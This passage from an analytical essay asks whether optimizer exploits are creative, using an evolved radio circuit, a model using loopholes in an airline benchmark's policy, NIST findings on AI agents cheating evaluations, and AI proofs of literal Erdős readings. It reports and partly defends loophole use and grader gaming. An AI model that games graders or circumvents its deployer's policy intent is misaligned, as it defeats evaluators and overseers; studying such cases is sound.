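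The samples were 100 microseconds apart, so a signal had to look steady for only about two milliseconds. The formula also doesn't distinguish a signal that a circuit generates from one that it picks up from outside. Layzell had guarded against one outside signal, the 50 Hz hum of British mains electricity, by giving no reward for frequencies at or below 60 Hz. He evidently didn't want circuits to score by repeating a signal already in the room, but he hadn't thought of radio signals.

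Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, which came within 1% of the target frequency with an output of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits scored well, but Bird and Layzell examined them with an oscilloscope and found signals of only 10 to 50 millivolts, with a rapidly fluctuating frequency. These circuits seemed to be amplifying radio waves from nearby computers.

To receive radio waves, a circuit needs an aerial and a very high input impedance, meaning that almost no current flows into its input. Bird and Layzell traced both to the circuit board. Its printed metal tracks served as the aerial, and they were connected to an open switch with an impedance of at least 100 million ohms. The output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close to the circuit and fell again if the person was earthed, which confirmed the high impedance. This test doesn't show where the signals came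 from, which may be why Bird and Layzell write that it "seems" the circuits had amplified them.

They also couldn't say exactly how the radio had evolved. Bird guesses that a single mutation probably made reception possible, according to a *New Scientist* report excerpted in Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002).

### A bad oscillator and a new sensor

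The radio was useless as an oscillator because it generated no regular signal of its own. Its output was weak and unsteady, and moving the board away from the computers would presumably have eliminated it. It is a clear case of what Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, calls reward hacking.

Some of the circuits that did oscillate stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They too depended on their surroundings, so this dependence was not what made the radio an exploit. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, says the soldering iron affected the radio, but Bird and Layzell report the effect in these other circuits.

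Bird and Layzell presented the radio as a result about sensors. Researchers had used artificial evolution to improve sensors, but mostly in simulations, where the programmer must specify in advance what a sensor can respond to. A simulated robot cannot evolve sensitivity to light if the simulation has no light. The radio responded to something nobody had specified as an input. Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had built a new sensor in a comparable way. In 1958 the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask grew metal threads in a dish of solution and rewarded them with extra current. In about half a day, the device could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one.

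They compare this to biological evolution, in which a bone that once supported a fish's gills became part of the mammalian ear. They argue that new sensors can arise in this way only in physical devices whose parts have no fixed function and respond to many features of their surroundings. The radio shows that such a device can acquire a new sensor, which supports part of this claim. It is weaker evidence that a simulation could never do the same. For that, they rely on a separate argument about what programmers have to specify.

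### Solutions, fault reports and findings

The radio shows that an exploit can fail at its task and still be worth something. Its worth could be of three kinds:

- **A solution** does what the designer wanted done. An exploit, by definition, is not a solution in this sense.
- **A fault report** reveals a mistake in the objective, the simulator or the equipment.
- **A finding** tells people something about the world that remains true after they have repaired the experiment.

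*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2020 collection of anecdotes by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, includes an example of a fault report. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller that would brake aircraft gently as they landed on a carrier. He became suspicious when nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. The controllers were applying so much force that the number became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no strain on the plane or the pilot. The controllers would have been disastrous on a real carrier, but they exposed an error in the simulator.

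The radio also revealed a fault in the fitness function, which rewarded circuits for amplifying noise. But if revealing a fault is enough to make an exploit valuable, nearly every exploit people notice will qualify, because each one reveals a gap between an objective and what its designer meant. The value condition would then exclude only exploits of faults people already knew about, which are unlikely to be original.

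Findings are rarer. The designers of the CoastRunners boat mostly learned about their own choice of reward, whereas researchers learned something from the radio about how physical devices can acquire sensors. The distinction isn't sharp, because the aircraft controllers were useless, but studying their failure led Feldt to a useful method of testing software with evolution. Lehman and colleagues say others later recognized this as important early work in a new branch of software engineering.

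Findings also count against one premise of the argument that no exploit is creative, namely that an optimizer's product is valuable only if it serves the designer's intent. Here the designer of the fitness function co-wrote a paper explaining why a circuit that defeated it was interesting. No one from another field had to overrule him, as may happen when fields disagree about work like EURISKO's fleets.

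Layzell seems to have wanted a 25 kHz oscillator, failed to get one from this circuit, and valued what he got for another reason. A defender of the premise could say that he had a broader intent, because he had built the motherboard to investigate hardware evolution and the radio served that purpose. But if the intent behind an experiment includes learning anything interesting, an informative failure achieves the intended outcome and no longer counts as an exploit. We would then be keeping the premise only by reclassifying the cases that count against it.

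### What Lehman and colleagues mean by "creative"

Lehman and colleagues call biological evolution highly creative. At a minimum, they mean that its solutions are complex, surprise people and "would be deemed creative if produced by a human." They extend the claim to evolution in computers. The radio isn't among their anecdotes, but it is a good case for trying out these criteria.

Suppose an engineer had to make a 25 kHz oscillator from ten transistors and handed in a radio receiver. We would probably call it a lucky mistake if the engineer had wired it by accident. But if the engineer had noticed that the examiner would measure the output for only two milliseconds, and had used the board's tracks to pick up a signal from the examiner's computer, we might call it an ingenious cheat. Lehman and colleagues would presumably call the engineer creative in the second case, since they point out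 that people often call lawyers creative for finding subtle loopholes.

The test doesn't specify which engineer to imagine, and whether the radio passes depends on that choice. The engineer who cheats deliberately seems ingenious largely because they understood the examination and saw a way around it. The genetic algorithm had no such understanding, so this comparison gives it credit for something it didn't do. The engineer who succeeds by accident is a closer match because they didn't understand either, but this comparison leaves out that the algorithm repeatedly tested circuits and kept the better ones.

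In Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Layzell describes his reaction to the radio as "a mixture of respect and humor", like the pleasure of seeing a child solve a common problem in an original way. This is some evidence that an informed person would consider the radio creative. But it is one person's reaction to his own experiment, and people can be charmed by a child's solution whether or not it works.

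The wording of the test mentions surprise and complexity but not value. Surprise alone would admit far too much, since Lehman and colleagues define it as an outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected, and a blown fuse can meet that definition. Value comes in indirectly, through the word "solutions" and through the people who would judge whether a solution is creative. If those people require a creative product to be valuable, the test does too, by whatever standard of value they use.

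Later in the article they explicitly adopt the standard definition of creativity, to avoid a "semantic and philosophical quagmire", and take "effective" to mean functional. In nature, they explain, evolution's inventions have to pass the test of reproduction. The nearest equivalent in an engineering experiment is the fitness function, and the radio was effective by that measure because it scored well.

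They don't apply this measure consistently. Under the heading "Creative Program Repair", they describe a program that was supposed to sort numbers but always returned an empty list, which passed the test because an empty list has nothing out of order. Calling that creative makes sense if effective means passing the test. But they call Feldt's controllers "an exceedingly poor solution to the actual problem", which judges them by what he wanted. They also put "legitimate" solutions that went beyond what the experimenters expected in a separate category. The inconsistency does little harm in an article meant to document surprises rather than settle a definition. But nobody can cite the article as evidence that exploits meet the value condition, because it judges some exploits by the stated objective and others by the designer's intent.

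Following the researcher Peter Cariani, Bird and colleagues distinguish systems that only recombine the basic elements they already have from systems that produce new ones. The difference is like that between forming new words from an alphabet and adding letters to it. They call producing new elements "creative emergence", and the radio qualifies because it made a new kind of sensor. This sense of "creative" doesn't involve value, so the radio would qualify even if nobody had any use for it.

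Boden uses the radio to answer critics who say that AI can never produce a fundamentally new capacity. But novelty is only half of what she requires for creativity. The other half is value, for which she relies on "socially generated judgments". So she can treat the radio as a real transformation without having shown that it is creative.

### Who made the discovery

If the radio's value lies in a finding, that finding may belong to Bird and Layzell rather than to the circuit. They found the aerial and saw what it meant for research on sensors, while the genetic algorithm registered only a high score. Without the oscilloscope, they might have recorded the circuit as another successful oscillator.

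Two of Lehman and colleagues' anecdotes support this objection. Carole Knibbe thought a result from her model of genome evolution was trivial until she mentioned it to the bioinformatician Laurent Duret. He saw that no model had predicted part of the result, and their conversation opened a new line of research. In another project, a master's student named Frénoy took an odd arrangement of overlapping genes for a software artefact until colleagues explained that such genes exist in nature. In both cases, it took an informed person to recognize the computer's result as a finding.

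One reply is that researchers can explain only what the search has already produced. Nobody on the team designed a receiver or suggested using the tracks as an aerial. Because of an editing error, the *Leonardo* article originally said of the aerial and the high impedance, "We achieved this to create the evolved radio". The journal printed a correction that changed "We" to "The circuits" and apologized for misrepresenting the experiment.

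This reply shows that the search was necessary for the finding, but that isn't enough reason to credit the search with it. Alexander Fleming could not have discovered penicillin without the mould that contaminated his dish, and we don't credit the mould with the discovery. Unlike the mould, though, the radio didn't turn up by chance alone. The algorithm kept the circuit because it picked up a signal, which is what makes the circuit a sensor. Still, the algorithm would have been just as likely to keep an ordinary oscillator with the same score.

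The objection is right that Bird and Layzell deserve credit for the claim that hardware can evolve new sensors. But the search produced the circuit, which was valuable to them as evidence for that claim.

Something can be useful evidence without being creative. Layzell's early failures confirmed that transistors rarely oscillate by chance, but almost any circuit that did nothing would have shown the same. The radio was interesting because of the particular way it worked. Unlike the raters of the robot hand, Bird and Layzell knew exactly what was new about the radio, and they valued the new part.

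## The airline agent that failed the test by helping the customer

Layzell wrote the fitness function that the radio defeated, and he was also one of the people who found the result valuable. When an AI agent serves a company's customers, one person may set the objective and another may value the result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for its language model Claude Opus 4.5 describes such a case, in a test where the model played an airline's customer-service agent. The airline's policy barred changes to basic economy tickets, the cheapest kind, and the test's designers expected the agent to refuse such requests. The model lost marks because it found ways to move customers to other flights without breaking the wording of the policy.

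The CoastRunners boat scored well but disappointed its designers. The airline agent was nearly the opposite case, because it failed the measure the testers had written but its developer praised the result as creative.

### How the test marks an agent

The test is the airline section of τ²-bench, a benchmark from the company Sierra. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, set out the original design. One language model plays the customer and follows a script that the agent can't see. The agent, another language model, has a written policy and a set of tools for finding, booking, changing and cancelling flights. After the conversation, a program compares the airline's database with the final state that the task's authors recorded as correct. The reward is

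$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}},$$

where the first term is 1 if the two databases are identical and 0 if they differ at all, and the second is 1 if the agent told the customer everything the task required. An agent that should have left a reservation alone and changed it therefore gets nothing, however well the conversation went.

This method works only if each task has a single right outcome. Yao and colleagues wrote each script so that the policy and the customer's preferences would together allow only one. To check, they ran an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo, read what it did and revised the script, repeating this until they were certain that no ambiguity remained. This check can't reveal a permitted solution that the trial agent never finds. The best model they tested passed only 35.2% of the airline tasks, so a more capable one could easily find a solution they had missed.

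They acknowledged that an agent might get full marks without succeeding. For example, it could process a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which would break the policy but leave the database exactly as expected. They suggested that an agent might still need full marks to succeed. The airline case counts against that, at least if success means following the policy and giving the customer what they asked for.

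### Two ways around the policy

Anthropic saw Claude Opus 4.5 get around the ban on changes in two ways:

- It cancelled the reservation and made a new one for the dates the customer wanted, on the grounds that this was not a modification.
- It upgraded the customer from basic economy to a higher cabin, which the policy allowed, and then changed the flight, which the policy allowed in every other cabin. It could also move the customer back down afterwards.

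Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, reproduces some of the model's written reasoning about the upgrade. The reasoning begins with the rule against modifying basic economy flights, then combines it with a separate clause under which all reservations "can change cabin without changing the flights". It says the upgrade would cost the customer more, but calls it "a legitimate path within the policy".

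In the system card, Anthropic adds that the behaviour appeared to come from empathy. When a customer needed to reschedule after a death in the family, the model's reasoning included the sentence "This is heartbreaking". The remark fits Anthropic's explanation but doesn't establish what caused the behaviour. Nobody had told the model to look for loopholes, but several versions that Anthropic tested during development used them.

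Cancelling and rebooking can be a legitimate way to change a flight. Yao and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with a customer who wants to change a basic economy ticket bought the day before. The benchmark's policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, so the agent properly offers to cancel the ticket and book another. Real airlines have similar rules. According to NerdWallet's *Basic Economy vs. Main Cabin*, the US Department of Transportation lets travellers cancel within 24 hours without penalty, and United doesn't allow changes to its basic economy tickets without cancellation. Anthropic doesn't say how long after booking the model cancelled, so it is hard to tell how much its rebookings differed from the one in the benchmark's example.

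### Five standards for one booking

There are at least five standards by which someone could judge what the agent did.

| Standard | Upgrade, then change the flight | Cancel and rebook |
|---|---|---|
| Grading rubric | Fails, because the right answer was to refuse | Fails for the same reason |
| Written policy | Passes | Passes if the policy permits the cancellation |
| Purpose of the policy | Depends on the purpose | Depends on the purpose |
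| Customer's need | Met, for a higher fare | Met, for the cost of a new booking |
| Developer's aims | Mixed | Mixed |

The policy's purpose is the hardest standard to apply. Anthropic describes a changed flight as an outcome the policy "was designed to prevent", but the airline is fictional, so nobody can ask its managers what they intended. AI proofs that answer the literal wording of a question by the late mathematician Paul Erdős raise a similar problem, because he can't be asked what he meant either.

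The Points Guy, a travel site, explains that big carriers introduced basic fares to compete with low-cost airlines on price while giving away little else. An airline with that aim presumably wants people who need flexibility to buy a more expensive ticket, so it may be quite content if a customer upgrades, pays the difference and then changes flights. If the agent then moves the customer back to basic economy and the airline refunds the difference, the customer gets the flexibility for free, which defeats the aim. But an airline might instead want to know early how many seats it has sold on each flight, in which case every change is unwelcome, whatever the customer pays.

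The customer was fictional too, so the agent didn't help a real person get to a funeral. But the customer's request was written before the model saw it, so it gives us a standard that nobody chose to suit the result.

Anthropic, the model's developer, says it trained the model to be a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant. That description doesn't specify whom the assistant should help when a customer and the business that deploys it want different things. Anthropic has reason to care about both, because businesses that buy its models need them to follow company policies and to be useful to customers.

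Whether the upgrade is an exploit depends on which text we treat as the stated objective. It can't be an exploit of the grading rubric, because it scored zero. Under the written policy, it is an exploit if the airline wanted to prevent all changes, but an ordinary solution if the airline only wanted to charge for them.

### "Aligned" to whom

Anthropic reports the same events in both documents but gives a different impression in each. In the system card, it calls both methods loopholes and says the model used them even when this conflicted with the policies' apparent intent. It credits the model with a close reading of the policy and "genuine helpfulness", but says the same behaviour reveals a gap between following the letter of instructions and following their spirit. In the launch announcement, it calls the upgrade "insightful (and legitimate)" and praises it as "creative problem solving"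 of the kind testers and customers had reported.

The announcement mentions the upgrade but not the option of downgrading afterwards. Readers therefore saw the version that is easiest to defend, in which the customer pays more for a better ticket. The omission is unsurprising in an advertisement for a new model, but it makes "legitimate" easier to accept than it would be for all the behaviour described in the system card.

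The announcement and the system card also give different reasons for the low score. The announcement says the model failed because its way of helping was "unanticipated", which suggests that the test's designers might have accepted it if they had thought of it. The system card says they expected an outright refusal. If they wanted the agent to refuse, they would have rejected the upgrade even after thinking of it.

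Anthropic concedes in the announcement that "in other contexts" finding clever ways around intended constraints could count as reward hacking, but doesn't say how those contexts would differ. One possible difference is whether the constraint protects somebody. Getting around a limit on how much of a drug a pharmacist may dispense would be more worrying than getting around a fare rule, even if the reasoning were equally clever. But the greater harm gives no reason to call one solution more creative than the other.

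In *Claude Opus 4.5*, a review of the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz asks of this case, "'aligned' to who?" AI researchers call a system aligned when it acts as people want it to, and here the airline and the customer wanted different things. Mowshowitz considers the behaviour aligned unless someone has explicitly told the agent to obey the spirit of the rules or to maximize short-term profit. He calls it "munchkining rather than reward hacking", after "munchkins", role-playing gamers who use the rules to gain every advantage they can. He would expect a human representative to do the same, and says some have done it for him.

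Mowshowitz reports that AI models disagreed about the case. When asked, Opus 4.5 found the decision difficult but leaned towards helping the customer, while Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 sided with the airline, Gemini most firmly. Their answers don't settle who is right, and Opus 4.5's approval of its own behaviour is especially weak evidence, but the disagreement shows that the customer's claim isn't obvious to every capable reader of the policy.

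Mowshowitz's advice to an airline that dislikes the result is "Fix the rule." Some players made the same argument about EURISKO's fleet. The advice is reasonable when one company controls one short policy, but it is harder to follow on a large scale. Mowshowitz quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who asks whether people have any idea how many similar loopholes American law contains and bets that they soon will.

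When Anthropic added a sentence saying that the policy was intended to prevent every path to a modification, and not only a direct one, the model stopped using the loopholes. Anthropic gives no figures, but the result suggests that the model would follow the policy's purpose once it was written down, which is the condition Mowshowitz sets. It is weaker evidence that the model had ignored a purpose it already recognized, because the added sentence may have stated the policy's original purpose or may have given a fictional airline a purpose it had previously lacked. In either case, the upgrade would then have broken the written policy as well, and the judges would have had less to disagree about.

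### Livingston's condition and whose end counts

The philosopher Paisley Livingston offers a way to separate whether a solution worked from whether it was welcome. Livingston, in *Explicating 'creativity'*, proposes that creativity is "originality in the devising of an effective means to some end". The end may be good, bad or indifferent. On this account, an action is creative if it meets three conditions:

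- The agent succeeded in performing it.
- The agent had never used those means for that kind of action before.
- The agent's use of them didn't depend on knowing that someone else had already used them for it.

Livingston's main examples are high jumpers. Valeriy Brumel set six world records with the familiar straddle technique, which was a great achievement but not a creative one. Richard Fosbury turned his back to the bar before taking off, and won an Olympic gold medal in 1968 with this new technique. Debbie Brill independently developed a similar jump about two years after Fosbury, and Livingston counts hers as creative too. All three wanted to clear the highest bar they could within the rules. The people who wrote those rules presumably hadn't imagined the Fosbury flop, and nobody thinks less of it for that reason.

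The requirement of success still excludes many new ideas. An elaborate new chess opening that usually loses is not creative if its inventor wanted to win. An early aircraft that took off and then crashed because it couldn't be steered can be a "creative failure", but only because part of the attempt worked.

The condition doesn't specify whose end a solution must serve when several people are involved. Livingston's examples suggest it is the end of whoever devises the means. He imagines a novice who wants to lose at chess and works out that bringing the king out early will help. He is willing to call this mildly creative, although the same moves would be hopeless for someone trying to win. His judgment doesn't depend on what the opponent or the game's organizer wants.

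If the airline agent has a goal, its written reasoning is the best evidence of what that goal is. The agent was looking for a way to change the customer's flight within the policy, and it found one. On that reading the upgrade succeeded, and the zero from the grading program is no more relevant than a judge's dislike of Fosbury's style would have been. The case is stronger for the agent than for the boat's program, because the only sign that the boat's program had a goal was the reward that trained it.

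But Livingston's definition requires the agent's use of the means to be *intentional*, and people disagree about whether a language model intends anything. If it doesn't, the definition excludes the upgrade and any other solution the model came up with, including one that the test's designers liked. To get any further, we have to use a person's end in place of the model's.

In some jobs it is clear whose end we should judge by. A lawyer works for a client, so we judge a loophole the lawyer finds by whether it helps that client. It is less clear for a customer-service agent, who works for the airline but spends the day solving customers' problems. If a human representative had thought of the upgrade, we could say that it was an effective way of helping the customer and also that it went against the airline's wishes. The airline might reprimand the representative while admitting that the idea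 was clever. Its complaint would be that the representative had pursued the wrong end, and Livingston deliberately left the question of whether an end is the right one out of the condition.

Any result is an effective means to something, so a defender could always find a suitable end afterwards. The airline agent's defender doesn't need to, because the customer asked for a different flight at the start. The radio does worse by this test, because nobody had wanted a receiver until Layzell's circuit turned out to be one. The circuit was valuable as a finding, but it was not an effective means to an end that anyone had set for it.

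Livingston's condition therefore supports judging value by the designer's intent only when the solver is pursuing the designer's goal. The airline agent had instructions from one party and a request from another, and at most one of them had reason to object to the upgrade.

The agent's originality is less certain than its success. Cancelling and rebooking was already in the 2024 paper that introduced the benchmark, and Mowshowitz had met human representatives who used such methods. So the agent wasn't the first to use them, but Brill wasn't the first with her jump either. Her jump was creative because she devised it without copying Fosbury. It is hard to show that the agent copied no one, because its model's training data included public web pages up to May 2025. The upgrade is a better candidate for originality, because the reasoning Anthropic published shows the model combining two clauses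 of the policy it was given. But the model might still have been repeating a trick from a travel forum.

### Cheating on a test

People who run tests have good reason to give the evaluator's intent more weight than Livingston does. Hamin and Edelman wrote *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (2025) for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task "is intended to measure" and how the evaluators implemented it, and solves the task in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement".

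Hamin and Edelman distinguish solution contamination, in which a model finds the answer somewhere it shouldn't, from grader gaming, in which it exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring. In one internal test of hacking skills, models were supposed to exploit a particular vulnerability in a server. Some instead crashed the server with a generic denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a machine so that it stops working. Hamin and Edelman found that at least 4.8% of the logs from this test contained a success due to cheating.

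In a background page to the same work, NIST explains that its definition depends on "the violation of the evaluator's intent". It doesn't matter whether the model broke an explicit rule, or whether it understood or should have understood what the evaluators expected. NIST treats a model's willingness to ignore the spirit of a user's instructions as a separate issue. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope action.

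NIST's choice makes sense for measurement. People use a test score to predict how a model will do on other work, and a model that crashed the server has given no evidence that it can exploit the vulnerability. Counting its score is also unfair to models that attempted the task as the evaluators intended. Both problems remain even if the model made an honest mistake or the shortcut was ingenious, so an evaluator can ignore both possibilities.

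The airline agent doesn't fit the definition well. It departed from what the test's designers expected, but it didn't solve the task by their standard or gain any marks. It also doesn't seem to have cheated in AISI's sense, if the written policy determined what was in scope. Its score was still wrong, but too low rather than too high. It got no marks for reading the policy more closely and finding a permitted solution, while an agent that refused at once got full marks.

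The scores suggest how much such problems can matter. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, another Anthropic model, were nearly tied on the original airline tasks, at 70.1% and 70%. On a version that Anthropic had corrected, Opus 4.5 led by more than ten points, 87.8% to 77.4%. The loopholes explain only part of this change, because Anthropic also fixed other errors in the tasks and their grading. Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 63% to 77.9%, though Anthropic doesn't report that it used the loopholes. Anthropic still considered the loopholes serious enough to advise against using the original airline section to compare models or measure how well they follow policies.

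Anthropic had an interest in the correction, since its newest model gained the most from it, but others also found faults in the expected answers. Computer scientists at Princeton University use only 26 of the 50 tasks in the earlier τ-bench airline test. Their page, *Benchmark*, lists the problems with the rest, including answer keys that contradict the policy. In March 2026, Sierra corrected wrong expected actions and ambiguities in its older tasks, partly with fixes from Anthropic. Its announcement, *𝜏³-Bench*, doesn't mention the loopholes, so it doesn't show whether the company now accepts the upgrade as a solution or has rewritten the policy to forbid it.

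An evaluator's intent can determine what a score means without determining whether the solution was creative. Suppose one laboratory runs the airline tasks to learn whether an agent will refuse a forbidden request, and another runs them to learn whether it can find every option the policy allows. The first would be right to mark the same conversation a failure and the second to mark it a success, because they are testing different things. But the upgrade did as much to satisfy the customer's request in both laboratories. If the evaluator's intent decided creative value, the agent would have been creative in only one of them, even though it read the same policy and found the same way to change the flight in both.

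## AI proofs that answer the literal Erdős problem

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems in papers and letters. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), some were ambiguous or unclear. Erdős died in 1996, so no one can ask him what he meant. The mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting the problems on a website in 2023, and where the wording was unclear he worked out the most sensible version. For an AI system attempting these problems, the stated objective is the wording it receives, and the intended outcome is an answer to the question Erdős had in mind.

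### Sixty-three correct proofs and thirteen answers

In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran a research agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia uses the company's Gemini model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and has a component that checks them. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that 212 responses passed this check. Human mathematicians then marked 12 as ambiguous, partly because some questions were open-ended, and reached a definite verdict on the other 200.

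| Verdict | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not an answer to the intended problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, and an answer to the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Sixty-three proofs were "technically correct", meaning the mathematics was sound apart from minor slips. A "meaningfully correct" proof also had to address the problem Erdős intended, either with a new argument or by citing a published one. Nearly four in five of the 63 failed this second test.

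Even the first test required some judgment. Aletheia's original proof for Problem 1051 relied on some "standard comparison theorems" without spelling them out. Four of the five mathematicians who graded it accepted this, and one thought it too loose. They still disagreed after discussing it, so the paper uses a proof from another run.

Feng and colleagues call the 50 unintended answers "technically valid but mathematically vacuous". Most came from ambiguous terms or notation. Aletheia hadn't been given the conventions on Bloom's site, so it often chose a valid meaning other than the intended one. Others came from copying errors on the site or mistakes in Erdős's own papers. Unlike the CoastRunners scoring rule, which had only one meaning, an ambiguous question has several literal readings, and Aletheia answered one of them. These answers still fit the definition of specification gaming, which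 doesn't require the solver to have looked for a loophole.

Only four of the 13 meaningful answers seemed to be new, and two of those solved just part of a problem. In five cases Aletheia had found a solution in the literature. In the remaining four it produced its own proof, but people later found an earlier one. Problem 397, for example, turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The team's experts thought that none of the four new results would justify a research paper by itself. The number of apparently new results fell from nine to four as the team and outside experts found more earlier work.

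### Problem 728 and its missing condition

A small omission can make a hard question trivial. Problem 728 concerns factorials, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. It asks how large the gap a + b − n can be if

$$a!\,b! \quad\text{divides}\quad n!\,(a+b-n)!.$$

If b equals n, the gap is a, and both expressions become a! n!. Every number divides itself, so the condition always holds and the gap can be as large as we like. For example, with n = b = 10 and a = 1,000, the gap is 1,000.

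Sothanaphan (2026) explains in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* that one way to exclude such answers is to require a and b to be at most (1 − ε)n for some fixed ε above zero, which keeps both clearly below n. Solutions are then harder to find. With n = 10, the numbers a = 7 and b = 5 work, because 10! × 2! is 12 times 7! × 5!, but the gap a + b − n is only 2. The interesting question is whether the gap can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of n.

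The wording on the site was still vague on 4 January 2026, when Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced an AI proof. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had supplied an informal argument, which Harmonic's Aristotle system had turned into a computer-checkable proof. The proof settled one version of the problem, but it wasn't clear that Erdős had intended that version. Participants on the site's forum discussed the wording, agreed on the version they thought he meant, and classed the proof as a partial result.

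The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the agreed version. The answer was yes, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof from the new argument. Forum members accepted the proof as a full solution.

The second proof needed real mathematics. It sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so that the gap is k. The condition then becomes

$$\binom{m+k}{k} \quad\text{divides}\quad \binom{2m}{m}.$$

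A prime p divides the right-hand side as many times as there are carries when we add m to itself in base p, by a theorem of the nineteenth-century mathematician Ernst Kummer. In the example above, m is 5, which is 101 in binary. Doubling it takes two carries, and the right-hand side, 252, is divisible by 2 exactly twice. The proof shows by counting that, for any large M, some m between M and 2M produces enough carries for every small prime at once, while none of the numbers from m + 1 to m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of one of those primes. The gap k can then be roughly any chosen multiple of log n.

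A forum participant searched for an earlier solution and found none. But when others asked Carl Pomerance, who had published on closely related questions, he said he could probably adapt his own argument to get a similar result, and then did. Barreto, who is also one of Feng's co-authors, stresses that the AI's argument closely follows earlier human ones. So the second proof answered the intended question but was only modestly original.

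### Problem 124 and what Erdős may have meant

Problem 124 is to determine when every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of certain powers. In *Formalization of Erdős problems*, a guest post on the Xena Project blog, Alexeev describes starting Aristotle on several open problems one Friday night in November 2025 and waking up to find that it had solved this one. Erdős had listed the problem as open in two collections published in 1997.

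The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, explains that Erdős left out a key hypothesis. Without it, the problem follows from Brown's criterion, a known test for whether every whole number is a sum of distinct terms from a list. Roughly, a list passes if no term exceeds the sum of all the smaller ones by more than 1, as with 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A harder version, which Erdős published with three colleagues in 1996, still appeared to be open when Alexeev wrote.

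The AI clearly solved an easier version of the problem, but it is less clear that it missed the author's intent. In Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion among users of proof-checking software, Bloom suggests, in what he calls pure speculation, that Erdős may have had the hard version in mind and miswritten it. He also finds it strange that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy solution, and takes this as weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it.

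If Erdős overlooked the easy solution, he may have meant exactly what he wrote in 1997, and Aristotle answered his question. The "intended" problem is then a harder one that he would presumably have asked if he had known about that solution. The intent of the sliding robot's programmer was incomplete in a similar way.

### What a proof checker confirms

Aristotle writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Passing this check is very strong evidence that a proof establishes the statement encoded in Lean, but no evidence that the statement is the question people meant, because the computer checks the proof only against the encoding.

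Alexeev found many statements that people had encoded incorrectly. The Lean version of Problem 480 required m to be nonzero when it should have required that of n, and Aristotle found a counterexample that exploited the error. Aristotle was helped by what Lean users call junk values, which the library assigns to expressions that normally have no meaning, such as 0 for 1 divided by 0. In Problem 56, the written conjecture lacked a hypothesis that mathematicians had apparently taken for granted. Two mathematicians had disproved the conjecture in 1994 with a counterexample in which one parameter was 212. Aristotle found a trivial counterexample with numbers like 2.

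A checker can stop an AI from quietly changing the statement it was asked to prove. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, accept a proof for their benchmark only if it proves exactly the statement in a trusted copy. The trusted copy could itself be wrong, so Bloom reviewed every statement that their software had translated into Lean.

They also describe a case in which the answer depended on the definition of "density". An AI agent disproved part of Problem 741 under one definition and proved it under another, while a third version remains open. Lean can check a proof of any of these versions, but it can't show which one is the right reading of the problem.

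The difficulty persists in much larger projects. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion, with about 230,000 lines of Lean. The proof concerned a version of the equations with an added force, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) records a dispute about whether the formal statement captured the informal one. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey whose authors include Tao, therefore separates checking a proof from asking whether the statement captures the intended problem and whether the result is new.

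Like Feldt's aircraft controllers, literal answers can help people find mistakes even if nobody wants them as solutions. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) lists several wrongly encoded statements among its proof-searching agent's discoveries, and Feng and colleagues plan to propose new wording for the problems behind their 50 vacuous answers.

### Failing on novelty

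Setting b equal to n in Problem 728 is correct but shows almost no creativity. Anybody who plays with the formula for a few minutes will find it, which is a simpler explanation than saying that Erdős can't have wanted such an answer.

Simonton's formula shows that the second explanation is enough. Suppose we judge usefulness entirely by the literal wording, so that u = 1. The answer comes to mind easily and we can see at once that it works, so let p = 0.95 and v = 0.9, which are again invented values. Its creativity is then

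$$c = (1-0.95)\times 1\times(1-0.9) = 0.005.$$

The boat's loop scored 0.855 with the same value of u. Someone who ignores Erdős's intent can therefore still call the trivial answer uncreative. This means such cases support the argument that no exploit is creative less than they seem to. That argument assumes that value depends on the designer's intent, but the trivial answer would be uncreative even if that assumption were false.

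A problem's age is poor evidence that its solution is original. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* reports Tao's warning that many of the easier Erdős problems have never received serious study. Bloom says the same of Problem 124, which he had added to his site before moving on. Aristotle's proof may have been the first, which would satisfy Boden's test for historical novelty. But Bloom considered it comparable to competition problems and suspected that the problem had already appeared in a competition.

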